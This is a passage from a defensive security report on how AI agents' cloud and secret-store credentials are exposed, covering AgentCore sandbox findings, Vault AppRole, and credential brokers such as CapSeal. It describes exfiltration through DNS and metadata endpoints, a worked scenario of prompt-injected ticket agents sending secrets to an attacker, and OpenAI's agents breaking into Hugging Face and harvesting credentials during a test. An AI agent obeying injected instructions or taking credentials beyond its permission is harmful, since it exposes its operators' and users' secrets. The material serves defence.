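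AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for what their roles permit. It also published a page, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials" in any network mode. But a customer who had read only the earlier promise of complete isolation might reasonably have attached a powerful role, relying on the sandbox to limit the risk.

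### The missing session token and an open DNS

In April 2026 Unit 42 published two more findings about AgentCore. The first was that the sandbox had another way out. Code inside it couldn't open ordinary connections to outside addresses, but it could still use DNS, which translates domain names into network addresses. A lookup reaches whoever runs the domain's name server, so code can send data out by including it in the name it looks up. The server can send instructions back in its answer.

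Unit 42 found this route after seeing that the metadata service contained a web address for uploading logs to S3. A machine that uploads logs needs some network access, so the isolation couldn't be total. In its published demonstration, Unit 42 sent a short placeholder rather than real credentials to a server it controlled, but an attacker could encode credentials and send them the same way.

This extends Sonrai's finding to an attacker who can't see the code's output. For example, a malicious package that an agent installs in the sandbox could read the role's credentials and send them out through DNS without the agent displaying them.

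Unit 42 also found that the metadata service in these microVMs answered GET requests without a session token, as version 1 of IMDS does. It doesn't consider this a vulnerability in itself for Code Interpreter, since that component exists to run arbitrary code, which can get a token anyway. Runtime, however, runs the customer's own application, which outsiders aren't supposed to program. If that application had a page reader that accepted any address, an outsider could have used it to read the role's credentials. Requiring a token would normally have prevented this.

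Unit 42 reported both findings on 17 November 2025. AWS changed its documentation to state that code in sandbox mode can reach S3 and use DNS. AWS recommends that customers who want complete isolation run Code Interpreter in their own private network, where they can add a DNS firewall. From 14 February 2026, all newly deployed agents required session tokens, and customers could turn off the old method for existing agents.

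According to AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime*, Runtime has blocked any agent that isn't set to require session tokens since 30 June 2026. This is a better fix than a new default, which would have left old agents running unprotected. Instead, they stop working until someone updates their settings.

### One permission that bypasses the agent

Requiring a session token doesn't protect a role's credentials from someone who can run commands in the agent's microVM. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes an AWS permission, InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, that lets its holder run a shell command inside a Runtime microVM with full administrator rights. The command bypasses the agent, so it reaches neither the model nor the application's safety checks. The command can request a session token, read the role's credentials and return them to the caller.

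The same permission works on AWS's managed Harness, which runs on Runtime. It doesn't work on a Runtime agent the customer has set up to identify callers by a signed web token instead of their AWS identity.

An attacker needs some access to the customer's AWS account to use this. For example, if they steal a developer's key that can operate agents but can't read customer records, they can use the role of any agent that can read them. Administrators may not realise that a developer has this permission, since it is included in any policy that grants all AgentCore actions and in AWS's ready-made policy for full access. An attacker who can also create AgentCore components and assign roles to them can pick a more powerful role than any existing agent has.

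BeyondTrust, which sells products for managing privileged access, found that Code Interpreter and Browser also expose their roles. An attacker who controls only a web page open in Browser can't send the PUT request for a session token, because browsers block such requests to other sites unless the site permits them. But an attacker who controls the program that drives the browser from outside can rewrite the browser's requests, and BeyondTrust used this to get a token and display the credentials as a page.

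When Unit 42 published its findings, Code Interpreter and Browser still accepted requests without a session token. This makes little difference to Code Interpreter, but an agent using Browser might only have to open the metadata address as a page to see the credentials of an attached role. The table combines BeyondTrust's findings with AWS's later changes.

| Component | Execution role | Session token | What the customer's logs record without extra set-up |
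|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Required | Required since 30 June 2026 | The text of each shell command |
| Harness | Required | Presumably as for Runtime, which it uses | The text of each shell command |
| Code Interpreter | Optional | Optional in February 2026 | No submitted code |
| Browser | Optional | Optional in February 2026 | No record of what the browser did |

CloudTrail, AWS's main record of activity in an account, doesn't log any of these uses by default. If a customer turns this logging on, it records who ran a command and when, but not the command itself. For Runtime and Harness, a separate log contains the command's text. BeyondTrust proposes searching that log for the metadata address, but Sonrai's experience with AWS's filter suggests that an attacker could easily keep the address out of the text. For Code Interpreter, customers can turn on a log that includes both the command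 and its output, and searching the output for credentials should be more reliable.

Sonrai points out that the logs record anything a thief does with the credentials under the interpreter's identity. If the interpreter reads files from S3 every day, a thief reading the same files is hard to spot.

### A default role that reached every agent

A thief's access through AgentCore depends on the agent's execution role, and Unit 42 found that one of AWS's own tools created very broad roles. The AgentCore starter toolkit deploys an agent with a single command and can also create its execution role automatically. That role could read the memory of every agent in the account, run code in every code interpreter, start any other agent and download any software image in the account's registry.

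An attacker who had taken over one agent needed a hard-to-guess identifier to read another agent's memory. But the first agent's role could also download the other agent's image, and Unit 42 found the identifier in a file inside that image. With the identifier, the attacker could read the other agent's stored conversations, including any tokens users had pasted into them, or plant false records.

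Attackers could also take credentials through the code interpreters, because an interpreter uses its own role, not that of the agent that calls it. An attacker who controlled an agent, even one with no sensitive data, could look for an interpreter with a more powerful role, run code in it and read that role's credentials from its metadata service.

AWS told Unit 42 that these automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system," and added a warning to its documentation. The advice is sensible, but developers tend to keep a configuration that works, and this one appears to. The operators who copied Anthropic's risky example workflow for GitHub made the same mistake. A toolkit that can identify the agent it is deploying could limit the role to that agent's memory and image.

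### Giving the role fewer permissions

Of the main defences, only a narrow role helps no matter how the credentials are stolen. AWS's example role for AgentCore can only read and write files in one named bucket, so a thief with its credentials can access only that bucket. On Vertex AI, narrowing the role requires replacing the default account with one the customer has created.

AWS also advises that a role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the component. This prevents the escalation that Sonrai demonstrated, because a user who steals the role's credentials gains no new privileges. It isn't sufficient for an agent that reads web pages or emails, because the people who write them may have no AWS privileges and may be able to steer the agent through the text. For such an agent, the customer has to consider which permissions a stranger could safely have.

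One role often has to serve many users, each with their own data. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a feature added in October 2026 that lets a single role restrict each session to its own data. The feature requires the newer version of the Runtime platform. With it, credentials stolen from one session should give access to only one customer's files, even if the assistant serves a thousand customers.

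A customer can create Code Interpreter and Browser without a role, and then the metadata service has no customer credentials to return. An interpreter that only calculates or draws charts usually needs no role, because the agent can pass it the data. If the agent needs something from AWS, Sonrai recommends a small function that performs one fixed operation, such as fetching a given invoice, so the model's code never gets general access to the service.

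Customers should also limit who can run commands beside an agent. BeyondTrust recommends denying InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand throughout an organisation to all but a few approved identities. Sonrai noted in 2025 that AgentCore didn't support policies attached to its resources. AWS has since added them for Runtime, and in November 2026 it introduced rules that an organisation can apply to AgentCore resources across all its accounts.

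### Blocking the endpoint and requiring tokens

On a machine that the customer controls, a network rule can stop an agent's code from reaching the metadata endpoint. But the harness may need the endpoint, for instance to get credentials for calling the model. If the harness and the agent's code run side by side under the same account, a rule that blocks one will usually block the other. Running the code in a separate container or on a separate machine solves this, because the rule can then apply to the code alone. Unit 42 recommends this set-up for code interpreters, and found that their default containers are often not restrictive enough.

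A tool that fetches web pages can refuse to connect to the metadata address and private addresses. It has to check the address it actually connects to, since a harmless-looking name or a redirect can lead to a blocked one. A network rule outside the tool is more dependable because it applies to every connection, whatever address the model wrote.

Requiring session tokens is the easiest of these measures, and on ordinary AWS machines it means changing one setting. It protects agents whose tools can only fetch an address, such as a page reader. An agent with a shell also needs a blocked endpoint or a narrow role. The hop limit can help if the agent's code runs in a container, but the customer first has to check whether other containers on the machine depend on the metadata service.

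Expiry after a few hours gives these credentials only limited protection. A thief who can still steer the agent or run code on the machine can get new ones from the endpoint. Even a single theft can have lasting effects if the role can open a store of long-lived passwords, because those passwords will keep working after the role's credentials expire.

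## Vault AppRole and other secret stores

Besides temporary cloud credentials, a program may need a database password or an API key for another company's service. Many companies keep these in a secret store such as HashiCorp's Vault. The program needs login details to use the store, and an agent that can read those details can log in too.

### How a program logs in through AppRole

HashiCorp's *Authentication for applications* compares the two values in an AppRole login, the RoleID and the SecretID, to a username and password. Suppose a company's agent writes a weekly sales report and needs the password for the sales database.

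A Vault administrator first writes a policy, which lists paths in the store and what a client may do at each. The report agent's policy lets it read one path, which holds the database password. The administrator then creates a role, attaches the policy to it and sets limits, such as how long a login lasts.

Vault gives the role a RoleID, a fixed identifier that HashiCorp doesn't consider secret, so the company running the agent can put it in the agent's software image. Vault also generates a random SecretID for the role on request. Usually the program that deploys the agent requests the SecretID and delivers it to the agent.

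The harness sends both values to Vault. If they match and the SecretID is still valid, Vault returns a client token. The harness includes this token in every later request, and Vault checks the token's policy before it releases anything. In this example, the policy lets the harness read the sales password but not the payroll password.

The client token is a bearer credential, so someone who steals it can use it without the RoleID or the SecretID. Someone who steals the RoleID and the SecretID can request new client tokens for as long as the SecretID works, and by default there is no limit on the number of requests.

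According to HashiCorp's documentation, an administrator can also turn off the SecretID requirement. The RoleID is then enough to log in, unless the role has other restrictions, and many people may be able to open the image that contains it.

### Secret zero

A company that moves its passwords from configuration files into Vault still has to keep one credential outside it, because the program needs something to log in to Vault with. If the company encrypts that credential, the program needs a decryption key instead. Security engineers call this the secret zero problem.

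HashiCorp describes two ways to deal with it. In the first, the platform that runs the program gives it an identity that Vault can check. On AWS, the program signs a request to look up the identity behind its credentials and gives the signed request to Vault. Vault forwards it to AWS and checks whether the returned identity is allowed to use the role. Nobody has to deliver a SecretID, but the program usually gets its signing credentials from the metadata endpoint, which an agent's code can often reach too.

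Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines in groups called pods, can provide an identity in a similar way. By default it puts a token file in every pod, as the security vendor Delinea points out in *Every credential was a read* (2026). A program can log in to Vault with this kind of token, and an agent with a shell in the same container can normally read the file.

The second approach is for machines that get no such identity from their platform, such as a company's own virtual machines. A trusted orchestrator, a deployment tool that already has access to Vault, creates a SecretID and puts it on the new machine. The orchestrator needs its own Vault credential, so this approach moves the secret zero problem to another machine.

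HashiCorp warns that an orchestrator able to deliver both the RoleID and the SecretID can also read the application's secrets. It advises companies to deliver the two values through separate channels and to give each orchestrator access to only one. But another HashiCorp guide, Jouini and Diaz's *Integrate brownfield applications with Vault Agent and AppRole*, has a single orchestrator deliver both. That orchestrator also holds a highly privileged Vault token that can create SecretIDs and policies. A thief with that token could probably get access to any secret in the store.

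Jouini and Diaz mention Jenkins and GitLab, two systems that build and test code, as possible orchestrators. Companies also run coding agents in such systems, as the attacks through GitHub Actions showed. If an agent there reads text from strangers, the orchestrator's token should be somewhere the agent can't reach.

### When an agent can log in as the application

If the SecretID is in the harness's environment, an agent with a shell can usually read it, just as Devin read its users' keys. An injected agent can then log in to Vault itself, read the secrets and send them to the attacker without sending the SecretID.

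Vault can't distinguish this from the application's normal work, because the RoleID and SecretID are correct, the request comes from the usual machine, and the policy permits the read. The audit log can show which role logged in, but not that the agent was following instructions in a support ticket. HashiCorp describes the same problem with shared service accounts, where the log identifies the account but not the user session or prompt behind a request.

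There appears to be no public report of an injected agent logging in through AppRole, but the tests of Devin and of Unit 42's investment assistant demonstrated the necessary steps separately. An AppRole login is a single web request, so it should be no harder for an agent than what those two did. Such a theft could also have happened unnoticed, since the login would look normal.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability and harvested credentials without any prompt injection. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders took cloud and cluster credentials, which the company then revoked and replaced. Its later summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that the agents read secrets and tokens from a pod's environment. According to Delinea, they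 also read a Kubernetes secret object that held 136 keys. Those credentials all belonged to Hugging Face, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents also used credentials that users of other services had exposed publicly and, in separate activity, gained access to tokens for OpenAI's own secrets-management service.

### Two agents with different logins

The limits on an AppRole login greatly affect what a thief gains. In an example with invented numbers, a company runs two agents that read support tickets. The maintenance agent keeps its SecretID in an environment variable, and that SecretID never expires and can be used any number of times. The agent's policy covers 40 secrets, all fixed passwords and keys.

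The report agent gets a new SecretID for each login, and each SecretID works only once. The SecretID arrives wrapped, meaning that Vault sends a temporary token that the harness can exchange once for the SecretID. The resulting client token lasts 20 minutes and can't be renewed. Its policy gives access only to the sales database password.

Both agents log in at 9:00 on a Monday. At 9:05 each reads a ticket that contains a hidden instruction to find credentials and send them to an outside server, and both agents follow it.

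The attacker gets the RoleID, the SecretID and a client token from the maintenance agent. If Vault accepts connections from the internet, the attacker can log in from their own computer and read all 40 secrets. If it accepts only internal connections, they can have the agent read the secrets for them.

The company doesn't notice the theft for four weeks. It replaces all 40 secrets every Sunday, but the attacker logs in again each Monday and reads the new ones, collecting 40 + 4 × 40 = 200 values in total. Replacing the secrets doesn't stop the theft because the attacker still holds the credential that opens the store.

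The attacker gets a SecretID and a client token from the report agent. The SecretID no longer works because the harness used it at 9:00, but the token has 15 minutes left and lets them read the sales database password. After 9:20 they can't read anything from Vault, though a fixed password will keep working until someone changes it.

| | Maintenance agent | Report agent |
|---|---|---|
| New logins with the stolen SecretID | Unlimited | None |
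| Secrets the attacker can read | 40 | 1 |
| Time left to read from Vault | Until someone revokes the login | 15 minutes |
| Values collected after four weeks | 200 | 1 |
| What the company has to replace | The SecretID and 40 secrets | One password |

The narrow policy does the most to limit the immediate damage. If the policy had covered 40 secrets, the attacker could have used the report agent's token to read all 40 well before 9:20. Shortening the token's life to two minutes wouldn't help much if the attacker reads everything at once.

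Replacing 40 secrets also takes much more work than replacing one, because each application that uses a secret needs the new value. HashiCorp cites Canva, the design software company, which had to divert many hours of engineers' time whenever it replaced fixed secrets on a large scale.

The report agent is still exposed when it logs in again. Its token lasts 20 minutes, so an eight-hour day takes 24 logins, each with its own SecretID. If the orchestrator leaves each SecretID in a folder the agent can read, an attacker still steering the agent can make it take the next one before the harness does.

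### Wrapping, use limits and address binding

Response wrapping is meant to reveal this kind of interception. In HashiCorp's example, the wrapping token expires after 60 seconds. If a thief exchanges the token for the SecretID first, the harness's own attempt fails. HashiCorp advises companies to monitor for these failures as a sign that someone else has read the SecretID. An administrator can also write a policy that makes Vault refuse to issue an unwrapped SecretID.

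A failed exchange can mean theft, but the harness may also have tried after the token expired. Someone has to check the audit log for an earlier exchange and where it came from. A team whose agents often fail to start could overlook this warning, much as METR's staff overlooked rejected requests.

Wrapping protects the SecretID only during delivery. Once the harness has exchanged the wrapping token, it holds the plain SecretID, and an agent that can read the harness's files or memory may be able to get it. If the SecretID is limited to one use, it stops working after the harness logs in. An expiry time eventually disables a SecretID that the harness never used. HashiCorp recommends always setting both, since the default allows unlimited uses.

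Neither limit applies to the client token, so the token needs its own limits. In the example, the single-use SecretID no longer worked by the time the attacker got it, but the client token still gave access to the store.

Address binding restricts the network addresses from which a program can log in with a SecretID. A separate setting restricts the addresses from which the client token can be used. With both in place, a thief can't use the stolen values from their own computer, but an injected agent can still use them because its requests come from a permitted address. If the maintenance agent's credentials had been restricted this way, the attacker would have had to steer the agent again each Monday to get the new passwords.

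A developer can easily set up address binding so that it does nothing. HashiCorp's sample configuration, presumably meant to show the format, lists a range that includes every IPv4 address. Copying it would not keep out a thief who connects over IPv4.

### Keeping the SecretID on disk

Single-use SecretIDs are secure but difficult to operate. Many applications can't log in to Vault by themselves, so companies install Vault Agent, a program with no language model, which logs in for them, renews the client token and writes the secrets to a file that the application reads. When the token reaches its maximum lifetime, Vault Agent needs a valid SecretID to log in again.

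Jouini and Diaz describe two ways to provide Vault Agent with a SecretID. In the first, Vault Agent deletes the SecretID file after reading it and keeps the value only in memory. A thief who copies the disk then gets no SecretID, but the orchestrator has to deliver a new one whenever Vault Agent restarts or its token reaches the maximum lifetime. If a delivery fails, the application may lose access to its secrets. In the second, the SecretID stays on disk so that Vault Agent can log in again without a new delivery.

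Jouini and Diaz recommend leaving the SecretID on disk unless a company already has advanced automation and staff available around the clock. This is reasonable for most companies, because people are tempted to remove the limits from an arrangement that keeps breaking. But a SecretID on disk has to work more than once, which gives a thief more opportunity to use it.

In their settings for high-security production, the SecretID lasts 24 hours and can be used three times, the client token lasts up to four hours, and the orchestrator replaces the SecretID every six hours. Vault Agent normally logs in twice in those six hours, at the start and again after four hours, which leaves one use for an unexpected restart.

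A thief who copies the SecretID can take that remaining use. Unless the company revokes the old SecretID when it delivers a new one, the thief can wait almost 24 hours, log in and keep the client token for another four. They could still have access almost 28 hours after the SecretID was issued. With the settings for development machines, where the SecretID lasts seven days and the token up to one day, they could have access up to eight days after it was issued.

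Vault Agent runs under its own user account in this design, so file permissions can stop an AI agent on the same machine from reading the SecretID. The file of secrets is harder to protect, since the application has to be able to read it. If the application is an AI agent with a shell, a command it runs can normally open the file, so an attacker doesn't need to log in to Vault.

Cognition's store for Devin had the same weakness. A company can avoid it by having a separate program, called a broker, use the secret on the agent's behalf.

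### Dynamic secrets

For some systems, Vault can replace a fixed password with credentials that it creates whenever a program requests them, each with its own expiry time. HashiCorp calls these dynamic secrets.

HashiCorp built a demonstration with LangChain in which employees ask questions about a PostgreSQL database in plain language. Each chat session gets its own database credentials, which expire after five minutes. The application logs in to Vault with a Kubernetes token instead of a SecretID. HashiCorp says the demonstration isn't ready for production. The company sells Vault, so it has an interest in presenting fixed credentials as unsuitable for AI, but short-lived credentials do have an advantage in this case, as the report agent shows.

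Suppose the report agent's policy let it request five-minute database credentials instead of the fixed password. The attacker could still request credentials from 9:05 until the client token expired at 9:20. The last of these would stop working by 9:25, so the attacker's access would end even if the company never discovered the theft.

An attacker may need less than twenty minutes to copy a sales database. Dynamic secrets limit how long the attacker can return for new data, but the database account's permissions determine what they can take in the meantime. An account that can read only last week's sales totals would be enough for the report and much less useful to a thief. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends few privileges and short-lived credentials, after finding that much of the Hugging Face intrusion relied on exposed service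 credentials.

Giving each session its own credentials also helps investigators. If every session uses the same database account, an investigator can't tell from the database's log which session copied the customer list. With separate accounts, the investigator can match the queries to a particular chat, and the company can revoke that chat's account without interrupting anyone else. HashiCorp's demonstration also records a session identifier with every request for credentials.

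Vault can create a dynamic secret only if the other system lets it issue credentials automatically. A small supplier may give each customer one fixed API key. Vault can store that key but cannot make it expire sooner, so the company has to limit the key's access with whatever permissions the supplier offers, and replace the key after a theft.

### A flaw in AppRole configuration

Software that handles AppRole logins can leak credentials even when no AI agent is involved. On 13 August 2026, HashiCorp disclosed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-8715, in Vault Secrets Operator, which copies secrets from Vault into Kubernetes for applications there to use.

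Several teams or customers, called tenants, can share a Kubernetes cluster, and each can normally access only its own part. The operator logs in to Vault on their behalf. Version 1.3.0 added a setting for the location of the file that contains the SecretID. HashiCorp intended this setting for the operator's administrator, but its *HCSEC-2026-28* (2026) explains that tenants with certain permissions could change it too.

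Those tenants could also set the address of the Vault server. A malicious tenant could therefore choose another file on the operator's pod and enter their own server's address. The operator would read the file, treat its contents as a SecretID and send them to that server in a login request. If the file held a credential with wider access to the cluster, the tenant could use it to gain more privileges.

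The operator rejected file paths that led out of a folder and confirmed that the target was an ordinary file below a certain size, but it didn't check whether a tenant should be able to use that file. Limiting either the files the operator would read or the servers it would send them to could have prevented the theft.

The attacker needed an account on the cluster and permission to create the relevant settings. HashiCorp's installation package includes ready-made roles that grant ordinary users this permission, so a company could have been exposed without any unusual configuration. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8715* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability catalogue of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.6 out of 10.

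HashiCorp fixed it in version 1.5.0 by removing the setting. Companies that used the setting have to put the SecretID in a Kubernetes secret and change their configuration to refer to it when they update. Removing the setting is a stronger fix than a longer list of forbidden files, because tenants can no longer name any file.

Consul, HashiCorp's software for connecting services on a network, had a similar flaw when it logged in to Vault through AppRole or with a signed web token. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19017* (2026), an attacker could make Consul read credential files outside the intended location and forward them. Its severity rating is lower, at 6.8, and the attacker must already have a privileged position in Consul. HashiCorp has also fixed this flaw.

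## Brokers that keep the credential away from the agent

An agent that can read credentials from a secret store such as Vault can also leak them. A broker is a separate program that holds the credential, makes the authenticated request for the agent and returns only the result. This design isn't yet standard. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a March 2026 survey, found that developers still handle agents' secrets in improvised ways.

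### How a request passes through a broker

Suppose the company with the ticket-summarising agent moves its helpdesk token to a broker on another machine. The agent sends the broker a request that names the service (the helpdesk) and the action (listing today's tickets) but doesn't contain the token. The broker identifies the agent and checks whether its policy allows the action. If it does, the broker adds the token and sends the request to the helpdesk's address. It then removes any copy of the token from the reply, records what happened and passes the tickets to the agent.

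A harness can also attach the token, but it often runs where the agent's commands can read its environment, as they could with Copilot. A broker protects the token only if the agent's commands can't read the broker's memory and files.

An attacker who steers the agent can still send requests through the broker, but can't copy the token and use it from another computer. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement for a group of agents in healthcare. An audit had found credentials scattered across shell settings, configuration files and project folders. The new design puts them in a program that runs in its own container beside each agent, so the agent's container holds no credentials.

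### Placeholders, network proxies and defined actions

One kind of broker gives the agent a placeholder and replaces it with the real key just before a request leaves. OpenAI's *Shell*, the documentation for a tool that lets models run commands, describes a version in which the developer ties each secret to a domain. The commands receive only the placeholder, and a separate program inserts the secret in requests to approved destinations. If a prompt injection makes the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server, the attacker gets a useless string.

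Existing code needs few changes to work with placeholders, because it reads the placeholder from the same place it would read the key. Some client libraries check a key's format before they send anything, so Varlock's open-source broker lets developers choose a placeholder that resembles a real key, according to its guide, *Credential proxy*.

A network proxy can instead add the credential to a request that has none. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running such a proxy outside the agent's environment. Docker's *Credentials* describes one for Docker's sandboxes. The proxy looks up the matching credential on the host computer and overwrites the header that should contain it, so it doesn't have to search the request for a placeholder.

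Both methods usually have to alter encrypted traffic. HTTPS encrypts a request between the program and the service, so a proxy between them normally can't insert a key. To insert one, the proxy has to decrypt the request, change it and encrypt it again, and the agent's programs will reject the connection unless the operator installs the proxy's certificate on the agent's machine.

A broker can also offer a set of defined actions instead of forwarding the agent's requests. Anthropic's example is a git tool that passes the agent's command to a program outside the sandbox, which adds the credential and contacts the repository. The broker makes its own encrypted connection, so it doesn't have to intercept one from the agent.

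| Form | What the agent sends | What the operator has to define | Who writes the final request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | An ordinary request with a dummy key | Which secret may go to which service | The agent, apart from the key |
| Network proxy that adds the key | An ordinary request without a working key | Which secret belongs to which service | The agent, apart from the key |
| Defined actions | The name of an action and its details | Every permitted action | The broker |

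A proxy with detailed rules comes close to a broker of defined actions. The *Credential proxy* guide for fnox, another placeholder tool, gives an example in which a GitHub token works only for one owner's repositories and only for reading, creating and editing. The proxy would either block a request to delete something or send it with the placeholder instead of the token. Without such rules, the agent can make any request to GitHub that the token permits.

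### How CapSeal restricts requests

Jin and colleagues presented CapSeal, a prototype broker of defined actions, in April 2026. It consists of a broker, a policy engine, an encrypted secret store, an audit log and an adapter that presents the system to the agent as ordinary MCP tools.

The agent's process first registers with the broker, which identifies it through the operating system instead of trusting the identity it claims. The agent then requests a capability, which is permission for a narrow kind of request, such as POST requests to a single path on a single server using a model provider's key. The policy engine grants the capability, refuses it or requires further approval.

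If the engine grants the capability, the agent receives a handle that refers to it but contains no secret. The agent submits the handle with the data it wants to send. The broker checks both, adds the credential, sends the request and removes credentials from the response. It can also produce evidence of what it did from the audit log.

A handle works only in the session that requested it, so a thief can't use it elsewhere. Each use also needs a new sequence number, a random value that hasn't appeared before and a recent timestamp, so replaying a captured request fails. These checks don't stop a prompt-injected agent, which is already in the right session and can make a fresh request.

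For web requests, CapSeal compares the body with a template of permitted fields. This blocks requests with the wrong structure but doesn't check what the text in those fields means. A message to a chat model has the same fields whether it contains a question or a customer list.

CapSeal handles remote logins over SSH more strictly. The broker runs the remote command itself, from an approved template with a limited number of arguments, and checks that the server's key matches a stored one. Jin and colleagues rejected SSH forwarding, an existing feature that lets a program use a key without reading it, because the AI agent would still have a powerful channel whose misuse is hard to limit.

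They set four security goals:

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Non-disclosure | The agent never obtains the secret or anything that would work in its place |
| Constrained use | Every request stays within the policy and the capability |
| Resistance to replay | A request can't work again, or in another session |
| Accountability | Nobody can alter the record of requests unnoticed |

These goals hold only if the broker, policy engine, secret store and log all work correctly. The operating system must also keep processes apart and identify them accurately, and the attacker must not have administrator rights on the machine. An administrator can read the broker's memory, so a developer who runs CapSeal on a laptop shouldn't give the agent administrator rights on it.

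### What CapSeal's tests measured

The paper reports results, although its abstract mentions only a prototype and an evaluation plan. Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent its secrets directly.

| Measure | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key revealed | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key revealed | 0% | 0% |
| Forbidden web request or SSH command succeeded | 0% | 0% |
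| Legitimate task completed | 100% | 100% |

CapSeal's results differ from the baselines' only in the first row. Neither baseline revealed an SSH key or completed a forbidden action, so those tests can't show that CapSeal's checks prevented anything. This is a serious gap, because preventing forbidden actions is the main reason to choose a broker with defined actions over a simpler proxy.

The API key result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Scripted programs with fixed prompts ran the tests, and the paper doesn't name a model. The rates of 100% and 0% confirm that the prototype keeps the key where its design puts it, but the tests provide little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who adapts. The published confidence intervals correspond to about 100 trials for each result.

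In tests against local services, CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. A model normally takes far longer to write the request, so speed is no reason to avoid a broker. Jin and colleagues also found CapSeal faster than two other systems, but they tested their own versions of those systems, rebuilt from public descriptions.

### The test of Corvic Security Vault

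Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, their employer's product, on 27 September 2026. They ran the test in their own account and chose the probes.

Code in the product's sandbox receives the name of a connector, a record that links a credential to a service. The vault adds the credential to requests to that service's address. Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, a source of economic data. They scored 16 probes and defined the expected result of each in advance.

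The test code searched its environment variables and 12 common file locations for credentials and found none. Its requests to the AWS and Google Cloud metadata endpoints timed out. It then called GitHub successfully, although the request it had prepared contained no login header.

The code tested whether the credential reached unrelated destinations by calling three services that return whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. The code also called OpenAI's API, which replied that authentication was missing. All 16 probes gave the expected result, so no unrelated destination received the key in this test.

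The FRED connector failed because the vault was set up to put the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the web address and rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues scored faulty connectors separately from security, so this failure isn't among the 16 results, but it weakens part of the evidence. Without a successful call to FRED, nobody can be sure the vault was adding that key to any request, so the key's absence elsewhere proves little. The GitHub experiment is more convincing because the connector it used had worked.

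Kenney and colleagues call their study small and say it can't certify the product. They didn't repeat the probes to measure variation, and they didn't test redirects or cases where the service meant to receive the credential was itself hostile. Fixed code ran the probes, so the study also doesn't show what an injected agent would do with a working connector. They propose running an established injection benchmark against the vault, which would be much more informative.

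They also scored eight threats from 1 to 25 by likelihood and impact, before and after adding the vault. The score for theft through an unrelated destination fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the vendor's opinion, but even the vendor rates its product as doing little about excessive permissions.

### Harmful requests that the policy permits

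A hostile ticket could still get the agent to paste another customer's correspondence into its reply, because the helpdesk broker's policy has to permit reading tickets and replying to them. The broker can check that the reply goes to the ticket's author, but the author is the attacker, and the broker can't reliably detect whose correspondence the reply contains.

Restricting what the agent can read works better. The harness could start a separate session for each ticket and identify the ticket's customer to the broker. If the broker then refuses requests for other customers' tickets, the agent has none of their correspondence to paste. The harness has to identify the customer because hostile text could make the model identify a different one.

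A broker can help against bulk theft and destruction by limiting how often an agent can send requests and how large they can be, as the one in *Caging the Agents* does. It can also enforce limits that a service doesn't offer. METR, for example, couldn't set a spending limit on its stolen key. If a broker on a separate machine had held that key, the thief would have had to send every request through it, and the broker could have blocked requests beyond a daily maximum.

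Limits are harder to set for an agent with varied work. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, notes that an agent may need to read a database for one operation and change a deployment system for the next. A policy that covers every possible task gives an attacker who hijacks the agent all those permissions at once. The operator can instead grant permissions for each task, but someone other than the agent has to decide what the task requires, because the agent may be following injected instructions.

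### When a service returns the credential

Some services include the request's headers in an error message or a debugging page. If the broker sends such a service the real key in a header, the reply can put the key in the agent's context window. Limiting the key to one destination doesn't prevent this, because the permitted service is the one that returns the key.

If a service's reply contains the key, a broker can replace the key with the placeholder before the agent sees the reply. Varlock describes this as a secondary defence, since its proxy doesn't check every reply and recognises only exact copies. The proxy can miss a key that the service returns only in part or encodes differently, much as Copilot's scanner missed an encoded token. Varlock advises developers to send a secret only to hosts that they trust not to return it.

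OpenAI's documentation says that secret values don't appear in the model's context, but doesn't explain what happens when a service returns one in its response. Its example uses a dummy secret with a website that displays the headers it receives. The Corvic test doesn't answer this question either, because the services that returned what they received were the unrelated destinations, which should never have received the key.

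### The broker as a target

A broker puts credentials that might otherwise be on several machines in one place, so a single fault can expose all of them. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* describes a broker that serves many agents, has its own login to the company's secret store, and can read every secret it uses. That login still has to be protected, which is the secret zero problem, but it is now on the broker's machine instead of the agent's.

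A broker improves security only if it is properly separated from the agent. fnox warns that its proxy isn't a sandbox. An agent running under the developer's user account can ignore the proxy, read its configuration or request the secret from fnox directly. Infisical recommends running its proxy on a separate machine that only the agents' machines can reach.

Bugs in the broker itself are another risk. Bhinder (2026), in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, warns that they can make the broker leak a key, insert the wrong one or fail open. Bhinder describes adding support for HashiCorp Vault to an open-source broker at TRM Labs. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, and Bhinder had other agents review it on the assumption that it was wrong. They found, among other things, that the broker never checked its own login token at startup, so a bad token would have caused a silent failure later.

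After each meaningful change, Bhinder also ran a demonstration in which a secret passed from Vault through the broker into a request. This is a good check that the broker works, but an operator would also have to test whether it fails safely when the policy service is down or a request goes to the wrong address. CapSeal is designed to refuse requests when its policy engine doesn't respond.

### What outbound network limits add

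A broker protects only the credentials it holds. The agent may also have source code, customer records or a forgotten key in an old configuration file. Outbound network limits restrict where the agent can send this data, and can prevent the agent from bypassing the broker. fnox recommends running the agent in a container or virtual machine that blocks all outbound connections except those through the proxy.

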